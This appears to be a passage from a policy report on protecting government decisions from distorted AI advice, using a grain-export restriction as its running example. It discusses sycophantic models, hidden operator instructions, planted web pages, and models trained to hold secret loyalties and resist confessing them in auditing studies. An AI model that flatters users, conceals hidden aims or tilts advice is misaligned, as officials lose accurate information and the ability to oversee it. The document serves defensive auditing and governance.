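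It can be reasonable for an AI's rating of a claim to change when the source is named. Loi argues that the source can be real evidence, for instance when an organisation makes a claim that damages its own interests. UZH News' *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends asking once with the source and once without, which at least shows the user how much the rating depends on it. Paired tests like this are easiest to interpret when the changed detail can't affect the right answer, such as a minister's hopes when the question is what an export restriction costs.

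Leaving the minister out of the prompt doesn't make it neutral, though. Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put American survey questions to six models and varied only how the person asking described themselves. When the person gave no identity, the models answered the 500 most partisan questions more like Democrats than Republicans 70–77 per cent of the time. That fell to 14–43 per cent for a self-described conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93 per cent for a progressive Democrat, possibly because there was little room to rise.

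When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to guess who had written the unsigned questions, 94 per cent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. A ministry that tests its AI adviser with anonymous questions may therefore learn how it treats auditors rather than ministers. The ministry should also test the adviser with askers who want opposite answers, since a trial with only the progressive Democrat would have found little sycophancy.

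### Measuring how much the minister's hopes count

Suppose the staff member gives the system a fixed set of documents and changes one sentence in the prompt, so that the minister hopes for a cost of 10 billion instead of 4 billion. The reported cost rises from 8 billion to 10 billion. The weight on her preference is the change in the report divided by the change in the hope:

(10 − 8) / (10 − 4) = 1/3

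If the rest of the weight is on the facts, the facts have a weight of two-thirds. This matches the earlier formula, in which disappointing the minister counted half as much as being wrong. She can now correct the reported 8 billion to the true 10 billion without knowing the adviser's priorities in advance.

Egorov and Sonin propose a more careful version of this test, which varies a person's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately. It works even when nobody can change the facts. The ministry, for example, can't make the restriction cheaper to see whether the brief changes. The invented figures below, in billions, show why hopes and expectations need to vary separately.

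| Minister hopes for | Minister expects | Report if only hopes count | Report if only expectations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a ministry changed the minister's expectation and her hope together, it would see only the first and last rows, where the reports are the same under both explanations. The distinction matters because an experienced minister's expectation may be evidence that deserves some weight, but her hope deserves none.

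Real answers are noisier. If each answer varies at random by about 1 billion, an estimate of the weight from a single pair has a standard error of 0.24, so a result of one-third could easily be due to chance. Twenty answers to each version would cut the standard error to about 0.05.

The staff member also has to keep the documents fixed, because a new prompt may change what the system retrieves. Repeating the test with the search switched on would show how much of the tilt comes from retrieval. Retrieved material can substantially change a model's decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model decided whether to approve requests under invented policies after seeing past cases. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases shifted its approval rate by 41 to 46 percentage points, and by 15 to 23 points with another set of cases.

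A paired test misses any distortion that affects both versions equally. If a hidden instruction takes 1 billion off every estimate, the reports fall from 8 and 10 billion to 7 and 9 billion. The measured weight is still one-third, and the minister's correction now gives 8.5 billion.

Written answers are harder to compare than numbers, so testers often have another AI model score them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two AI judges left 555 of 700 answers about abortion unscored, nearly always because they classed the answer as a refusal to take a position. A human coder had scored 208 of those 555 as leaning slightly to one side. A test that discards evasive answers can therefore miss a mild lean, which may be the kind that matters most in a brief.

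### Known answers, second models and later results

A hidden instruction to prefer low estimates should show up in a test with a known answer. A ministry could write twenty fictional studies whose estimates average 10 billion and ask the system for a summary. If the system keeps reporting 7 billion, something is lowering the figure, though the test doesn't show whether the cause is the model, the system prompt or the search. Questions about real past decisions would be more natural, but the model's training data may include the outcomes.

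A test's value also depends on who supplies the right answers. The Romanian study, *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models guess the official justification for each of 15 bills. The three best averaged over 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the government documents. Models did well on routine bills, such as those adopting EU rules, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. An official justification records the reasons politicians chose to give, so a high score doesn't prove that a model's analysis is sound. An AI judge awarded the scores, and the study warns that a judge with similar training may share the models' blind spots.

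A second model is most useful when the first one's developer has a stake in the answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) used 25 kinds of question about company controversies, such as whether a news story was correct and how it reflected on the chief executive, to compare models' answers about their own developers with their answers about other companies. Some models played down their own developers' controversies more. An official who is deciding how to regulate an AI company should at least ask a competitor's model as well.

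Agreement between models is weaker evidence of sound advice than it seems. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from three companies to advise 36,300 invented voters in Japan's general election. All five converged on recommending the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. According to Stanford APARC, the researchers think the information the models could retrieve may have mattered as much as their training. If a minister asked all five for a figure on grain, they might likewise give the same answer because they all found it on the same website.

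Comparing the answers that different users get can reveal sycophancy. For example, if the trade and finance ministers ask the same tool the same question and get cost estimates of 8 billion and 12 billion, sycophancy is a likely cause of the difference. *AI Pandering* (2026) automates this comparison by having AI-driven users with different political personas talk to ChatGPT and Grok. Inside a government, someone would need to see both ministers' conversations, which rival ministers may not want to share.

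Comparing predictions with later results is the most convincing check, but it can make an honest adviser look biased. Suppose every restriction costs 10 billion, and an honest adviser estimates 8 billion half the time and 12 billion the other half. If the minister imposes a restriction only when the estimate is below 10 billion, each one she imposes will cost 2 billion more than predicted. The ministry can avoid this problem by also scoring predictions that don't affect its choice, such as next month's bread price.

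| Cause of the tilt | Paired test | Known answers | Other models | Other users | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Catches it | Only if the question reveals a wish | Often miss it, since most models flatter | Catch it if their wishes differ | Catch it slowly |
| Operator's hidden instruction | Misses it if both versions are affected | Catch it on the right subject | Catch it if run outside the operator's tool | Miss it if they share the tool | Catch it slowly |
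| Planted pages | Catches them if the tester removes the pages | Usually miss them | Miss them if they find the same pages | Usually miss them | Too late for that decision |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Only if the changed detail is the trigger | Only if the question contains the trigger | Catch it if the other model lacks the loyalty | Only if the trigger concerns the user | Usually too few cases |

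### Audits for hidden aims

Researchers have also tried to find hidden aims directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and ran a blind auditing game in which auditors had to find it. The exercise covered eight auditing techniques, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI investigator so that they could repeat their audits thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which had another AI write many varied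 openings for the model to continue.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had created the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool brought little or no improvement on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Tools that look inside a model helped mainly when the behaviour was easier to detect. Someone who deliberately builds a secret loyalty into a model would presumably choose a method that makes it harder to detect.

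Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, because a ministry with ten suspicions about its adviser would still have to find out which one was true. Every model in the benchmark was concealing something, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly suspect a model that wasn't.

A tilt with a narrow trigger is even harder to detect. Suppose an adviser distorts its figures only on one subject in 200, for one country in 50 and for one kind of user in ten. A random question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting all three conditions, and 10,000 random questions have only about a 10 per cent chance of meeting them at least once. The tester would also have to recognise the distortion. In the earlier example, detecting a 10 per cent tilt took 32 briefs, and getting 32 that meet all three conditions would take about 3.2 million random questions.

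Unlike an outside auditor, a ministry knows what it is about to decide. If it is considering limits on exports of AI chips, it can ask the system the real question, then ask again with "AI chips" replaced by "machine tools" and every figure unchanged, and compare the answers. The real question will contain any trigger that would distort the answer. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they knew whom the model secretly favoured, because they still had to guess the trigger.

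### The records an investigator would need

All these tests require somebody to be able to run the system as it was when it produced the advice. If the minister learns a year later that the restriction cost 10 billion rather than the 4 billion given in the brief, an investigator would need to reconstruct how the lower figure was produced.

An investigator first needs the prompt, the system prompt and anything the system had stored from earlier conversations, since a wish the minister mentioned in March can affect an answer in June. The investigator also needs the exact model version and its settings, because otherwise a repeat of the question may go to a newer model that no longer has the fault. The ministry should save copies of the retrieved documents because web pages change and an attacker can delete planted ones after the system has used them. A list of what the search found but did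 not pass to the model would show whether the search had found the fifteen higher estimates.

An investigator needs the system's original answer and every later edit, with the editor's name and the time of the edit. If the system wrote "Between 7 and 15 billion, most likely 10" and the minister read "4 billion", a later edit introduced the distortion, not the model.

Few governments seem to require all this. AlgorithmWatch found that the UK's AI Playbook tells officials to review AI outputs but assumes they can identify what the AI contributed. It also found that German federal guidelines call for "traceable results" but leave each authority to decide which steps can use AI without losing traceability. Technical standards are further along, though they can't make ministers use systems that keep good logs. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on how AI systems keep logs, entered its final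 draft ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026).

Private accounts are the largest gap in the records. When a minister consults a chatbot on her own phone, the ministry has no copy, she can delete the conversation, and the company may keep it only for a limited time. The House Democrats who want the White House's chatbot records may face the same problem.

Secrecy makes distorted advice harder to detect, even where records exist. Officials can't show a classified brief to an outside expert who would notice a missing estimate, and a ministry may not be allowed to send secret documents to a second company's model for comparison. But a minister who expects newspapers to publish her prompts may stop asking an official tool the frank questions that are worth asking, or ask them on her own phone instead. A government could keep the records sealed and let an investigator with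 the right clearance examine them.

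## How can a decision process withstand distorted advice?

Tests take time, and the grain minister has to decide by Friday. Some distortions, such as a narrow secret loyalty, might go undetected in every test she could run. A ministry therefore needs a process in which no single distorted source can settle an important decision, even if nobody finds the distortion. Similarly, when a bank requires two signatures on a large payment, theft becomes harder even if the second signer doesn't suspect the first.

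### Writing down a view before asking the AI

The easiest measure is for the minister and an official who knows the grain trade to write down their own estimates before anyone consults an AI system. If the official writes "9 billion, perhaps 6 to 14" and the brief gives 4 billion, someone has a reason to ask where the lower figure came from.

Some evidence suggests that people are less easily misled when they write down their own estimate before seeing advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People also liked those versions less. But in the city budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, every participant wrote a first plan before talking to the chatbot, and the biased chatbots still changed their budgets.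 A written estimate may therefore be more useful for showing that someone's mind has changed than for preventing the change.

Writing down an estimate takes a minister only a few minutes, though people may defend a figure they have written down even after hearing a good reason to change it. Staff should also keep the minister's estimate out of the prompt, because a sycophantic system would adjust its answer to match.

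### Advisers who argue for different options

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system he called multiple advocacy. The leader hears the case for each serious option from someone who believes in it, and a neutral manager makes sure every side gets a proper hearing. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable information, staff and influence, if the leader took part, and if there was enough time for debate.

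In the grain case, the finance ministry might argue against the restriction and the food ministry for it. The milling company would then have to mislead both, or hope that the finance ministry didn't check the figure. AI could help a small department match the analysis of a large one, which would bring George's first condition closer to being met. But if both ministries use the same model, they may both accept a false cost of 4 billion, even if they disagree about what to do.

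The evidence for multiple advocacy comes mostly from case studies of presidents, so it is hard to separate the effect of the system from the effect of a president who wanted to hear disagreement. Multiple advocacy also takes a lot of senior people's time, and advocates may exaggerate.

When nobody disagrees, a leader can assign someone to do it, but this is usually a weaker protection than sincere dissent. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people thought more originally when facing a sincere dissenter than when facing someone playing the part. George Ball, a senior diplomat, sincerely opposed escalating the war in Vietnam, but President Lyndon Johnson called him his devil's advocate, which made it easier to treat Ball's objections as a formality.

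An AI system can write the case against a brief in a minute. But if the same system wrote the brief, that case may rely on the same five low estimates.

### How much do extra AI advisers help?

Suppose an AI adviser has a 10 per cent chance of failing, meaning that it recommends the wrong decision because of tampering or some other distortion. A minister who consults three such advisers and follows the majority goes wrong only if at least two fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

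3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If advisers fail independently, relying on the majority of three instead of a single adviser reduces the risk of failure from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. But a common cause can also make several advisers fail at once, as when all three retrieve the same planted pages. This is called a shared failure. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure that affects all three, a single adviser fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and a majority of three fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077.

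| Number of advisers | Majority fails if all failures are independent | Majority fails with a 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Adding more advisers cannot bring the risk below 5 per cent. Reducing the chance of a shared failure from 5 to 2 per cent would help more, since three advisers would then fail only 4.7 per cent of the time. A ministry with money for a fourth AI system should probably spend it on finding out what could make the first three fail together.

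The minister could also have a person check the evidence whenever the advisers disagree, instead of following the majority. A distortion would then escape a check only if all three advisers failed together, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent without the shared failure and 5.1 per cent with it. About a quarter of decisions would need a check, and more in practice, because honest advisers often disagree too.

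### How independent are models from different companies?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

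Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much information a panel of such models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent advisers:

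n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would almost never have agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, so the correlation could be lower on questions with a clear answer.

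Better models still seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent advisers. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did.

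Taking a vote can be worse than trusting one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was sometimes outvoted. A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small sample that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, both with high confidence.

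In the earlier calculation, a shared failure rate of 5 per cent on top of an independent rate of 10 per cent gives a correlation of 0.31 between any two advisers. If the correlation were instead 0.56 and each adviser still failed 14.5 per cent of the time, a majority of three would fail about 9.7 per cent of the time. The two extra advisers would then prevent a third of the failures rather than nearly half.

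That comparison is rough, because the studies measured shared mistakes on test questions, not joint tampering. An employee who can edit Grok's system prompt has no access to Google's, so models from different companies may be close to independent against that threat. Consulting several models offers much less protection against sycophancy, or against planted pages if the models search the same web.

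It therefore matters whether two systems share suppliers, underlying models, search engines or document collections, which may not be clear from their product names. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior US official who told CNN that the internal AI tools of military and intelligence analysts are mostly copies of commercial ones. An official who checks such a tool against a public chatbot may be consulting the same underlying model both times.

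A weaker model can be a useful second opinion if it makes different errors. When Hossain and colleagues paired a frontier model with a small, openly available one, the correlation between their errors averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the group's equivalent in independent advisers from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three best models were slightly more accurate on their own than with the others (93.3 per cent against 91.5), so it makes more sense to use the small models to flag possible errors than to give them a vote. A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

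### Staff who can open the documents

A person who reads some of the original evidence can catch mistakes that every AI system shares, and a small random sample can be enough. The original grain brief used only the five lowest of twenty estimates. A staff member who read two of the twenty at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the brief left out, because the chance that both were among those five is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5 per cent.

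The check works only if the list of documents comes from somewhere other than the AI system, such as a ministry library. It can't correct a one-sided collection. The main expense is keeping staff who can read a study of grain exports and notice what is wrong with it, which the ministry may find hard to justify in years when the software seems to work.

### A second review before an irreversible step

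An incident from early 2026, first reported for CNN by Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, shows the value of checking intelligence a second time. During the war with Iran, an analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the chatbot combined secret and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it up the chain of command.

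Commanders prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had produced its conclusion, and stopped the operation. The account rests on four unnamed sources, and it describes an error, not manipulation. Still, the report's official formatting would also have helped an attacker who had planted the same conclusion, and the same review could have caught it. But the review came very late, and CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before.

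Delay can also improve a decision when nobody has made a factual error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He believed that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement, and it can't be tested.

A ministry can estimate roughly how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose the grain shortage the minister fears would cost 8 billion, and a restriction to prevent it would cost 10 billion. Imposing the restriction would waste 2 billion. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the brief has led her into this mistake, and a review would catch it half the time, the review saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 billion, or 100 million, on average. She should wait if the delay costs less than that. A step that could waste 20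 billion, or that nobody could undo, would justify a much longer wait.

### Control over the system's instructions

In the grain example, the operator's employee could tilt every brief on trade restrictions because one person could change the system prompt alone. A ministry can require two people to approve any change to the prompt or the list of preferred sources. It can also keep a dated copy of every version and let the staff who use the tool read those copies.

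The best evidence for requiring two people to approve changes to an AI system's instructions comes from xAI, where somebody got round the existing review process and changed Grok's instructions in May 2025. The incident also shows that people can evade such a rule, so the software should automatically reject unapproved changes instead of relying on employees to comply. Requiring two approvals still won't stop a manager who can choose both approvers.

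The drawback is that urgent repairs take longer, though a ministry could let any one person restore the last approved version. It could also require its supplier to report changes to the underlying model. The US government's new contract clause allows seven days to report a change that makes a model significantly more biased. The grain minister might already have made her decision by then.

### What do official rules cover?

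AlgorithmWatch reviewed guidance on AI in government and found that it commonly warns officials about invented facts and bias, which usually means discrimination against particular groups. These warnings are useful but would not help much with a brief that misleads using only true figures. Some guidance may even encourage sycophancy, because it tells officials to add context to their prompts, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer.

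The UK's AI Playbook lists forms of manipulation such as data poisoning and prompt injection among the security risks of AI, and it calls for meaningful human control. This advice is mostly for teams that build or buy a system. It is less useful to a staff member who has to decide whether a two-page summary is slanted.

The German federal guidelines call for traceable results and "digital sovereignty", which here means avoiding reliance on US companies. A European supplier might be harder for the US government to pressure, but its employees could still alter a prompt.

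US federal guidance goes further on deliberate bias. The White House budget office requires agencies to buy only models whose developers have not built in partisan judgements. The requirement applies to suppliers, so it doesn't address web pages planted by outsiders. Enforcement is also uncertain. FedScoop reports that in February 2026 more than 30 civic groups told the budget office that Grok's failures were incompatible with the administration's requirements, but several agencies still use Grok.

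*ICD 203*, a directive on analysis from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies (ODNI), comes closest to addressing tilt itself. It requires analysts to consider contrary information and forbids them to shape an assessment for a particular audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. That would rule out a flattering grain brief whether the cause was a bribe, a frightened analyst or a sycophantic model. Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) traces the standards to a law that made someone responsible for the objectivity of intelligence reports. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the standards date from 2007, and the director of national intelligence approved a revision in January 2015.

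The 2015 revision predates today's chatbots. Under it, analysts should be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, but one who relies on a language model can't fully know how the model arrived at its answer. The standard also doesn't apply to a trade ministry or to a president who asks Grok a question.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Do they address manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Playbook | Civil servants who build, buy or use AI | Partly, as a security risk; little on slanted summaries |
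| German federal guidelines | Federal authorities | Indirectly, through traceable results and less reliance on US companies |
| US budget office memo | Agencies that buy language models | Yes, if a supplier builds in partisan judgements; not if outsiders plant material |
| ICD 203 | US intelligence analysts | Yes, for any assessment shaped to suit an audience or agenda; no method for checking an AI system |

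### Will leaders follow the procedure?

Many leaders choose advisers for their loyalty and ignore procedures that get in their way. George's system depends on a president who wants to hear disagreement, so a leader like Stalin would not have adopted it. Rules on how staff should check a brief would not have covered the questions about Venezuela that Trump reportedly asked Grok himself.

This objection is strong against any measure a leader can switch off, but weaker against arrangements outside the leader's control. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office publishes cost estimates for most bills that committees approve, whether or not the president likes the result. A grain minister who knew an independent office would publish its own figure would have a reason to check hers first. She could still ignore the office's figure, but she would have to explain why.

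Suspicion of AI can also become an excuse to reject honest advice. A minister who dislikes an honest estimate of 10 billion could say that someone must have tampered with the system. The ministry should therefore choose its checks before anyone sees the advice, and apply them whether or not the advice is welcome.

### What does caution cost?

Safeguards take time, and some decisions can't wait. If a neighbouring country does ban grain exports overnight, a ministry that spends a week comparing AI systems may run out of grain before it acts. It helps to agree in advance on a shorter set of checks for emergencies, perhaps one phone call to a known number and a reading of two documents chosen at random. The minister can also make a temporary decision and review the evidence afterwards.

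Refusing good advice may do more harm than accepting distorted advice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would still think and hold meetings at the same speed. Governments would then face many decisions that are hard to reverse and have less time for each. The paper recommends building AI tools that advise on decisions and removing bureaucracy that makes it unnecessarily difficult for governments to use advanced AI. Its forecast may be wrong, but officials already face a milder version of the problem when they have several hundred documents to read in a few days.

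Whether safeguards are worthwhile depends on how much useful AI advice they discourage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI briefs would improve 10 of a ministry's next 100 decisions and spoil 3. Using AI without safeguards gives the ministry a net gain of 7 good decisions, and banning AI gives it none. If safeguards prevent 2 of the 3 bad decisions and discourage staff from using AI in only one of the 10 good cases, the net gain rises to 8. If the same safeguards are so tedious that staff stop using AI in half of the good cases, it falls to 4, which is worse than having no safeguards. This calculation counts all decisions equally, so a ministry might reasonably accept the tedious safeguards for a decision where a mistake could never be undone.

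A ban may not even reduce use, since officials with a deadline can open a chatbot on their own phones.

### The grain decision with a modest set of safeguards

Even a small ministry could use a simple version of this process in the week before the grain decision. On Monday the minister writes down 6 billion as her estimate of the restriction's cost, and the trade official writes 9 billion. Staff leave both figures out of their prompts when they ask for estimates from two AI systems made by different companies, one that searches the web and one that reads only the ministry's own library. The trade official reads two estimates picked at random from the library's list, and on Thursday a finance official argues against the restriction. If the minister still wants it on Friday, she imposes it for four weeks and orders a second review before extending it.

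This might take four or five days of staff time and a second software contract. The shortage would again cost 8 billion, so the restriction makes sense only if it costs less.

| Distortion | What happens | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction lowers one brief to 4 billion | The other system gives about 10 billion, and the random documents probably include a missing estimate | Very likely |
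| Eight planted pages lower the web system's figure to 5.2 billion | The library system gives about 10 billion | Yes, unless the pages are also in the library |
| Sycophancy | The prompts don't mention the minister's hopes | Mostly prevented, unless a system remembers earlier conversations |
| A hidden instruction takes 10 per cent off, giving 9 billion | A gap of 1 billion between two systems looks normal | No, but it doesn't change this decision |
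| Most studies in both collections cover short, cheap bans | Both systems give about 7 billion, and the random documents agree | Probably not, unless the trade official knows the studies' limits |
| A caller with a cloned voice warns that a neighbour will stop exports | The minister now expects a shortage to cost 12 billion | No, unless someone calls back |

The process works best against large distortions in a single source. In the last two cases the minister restricts exports by mistake, but the four-week limit reduces the damage. By the second review, the neighbour's ships would still be sailing. If a three-month restriction costs 10 billion and the cost builds up evenly, four weeks would cost about 3 billion. Exporters who lose customers in those four weeks may not get them back, so the saving could be smaller.

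The process also can't stop the minister from restricting exports to win votes with cheap bread. But she would do so knowing that the best estimate of the cost was 10 billion, and the ministry would have a record that she knew.
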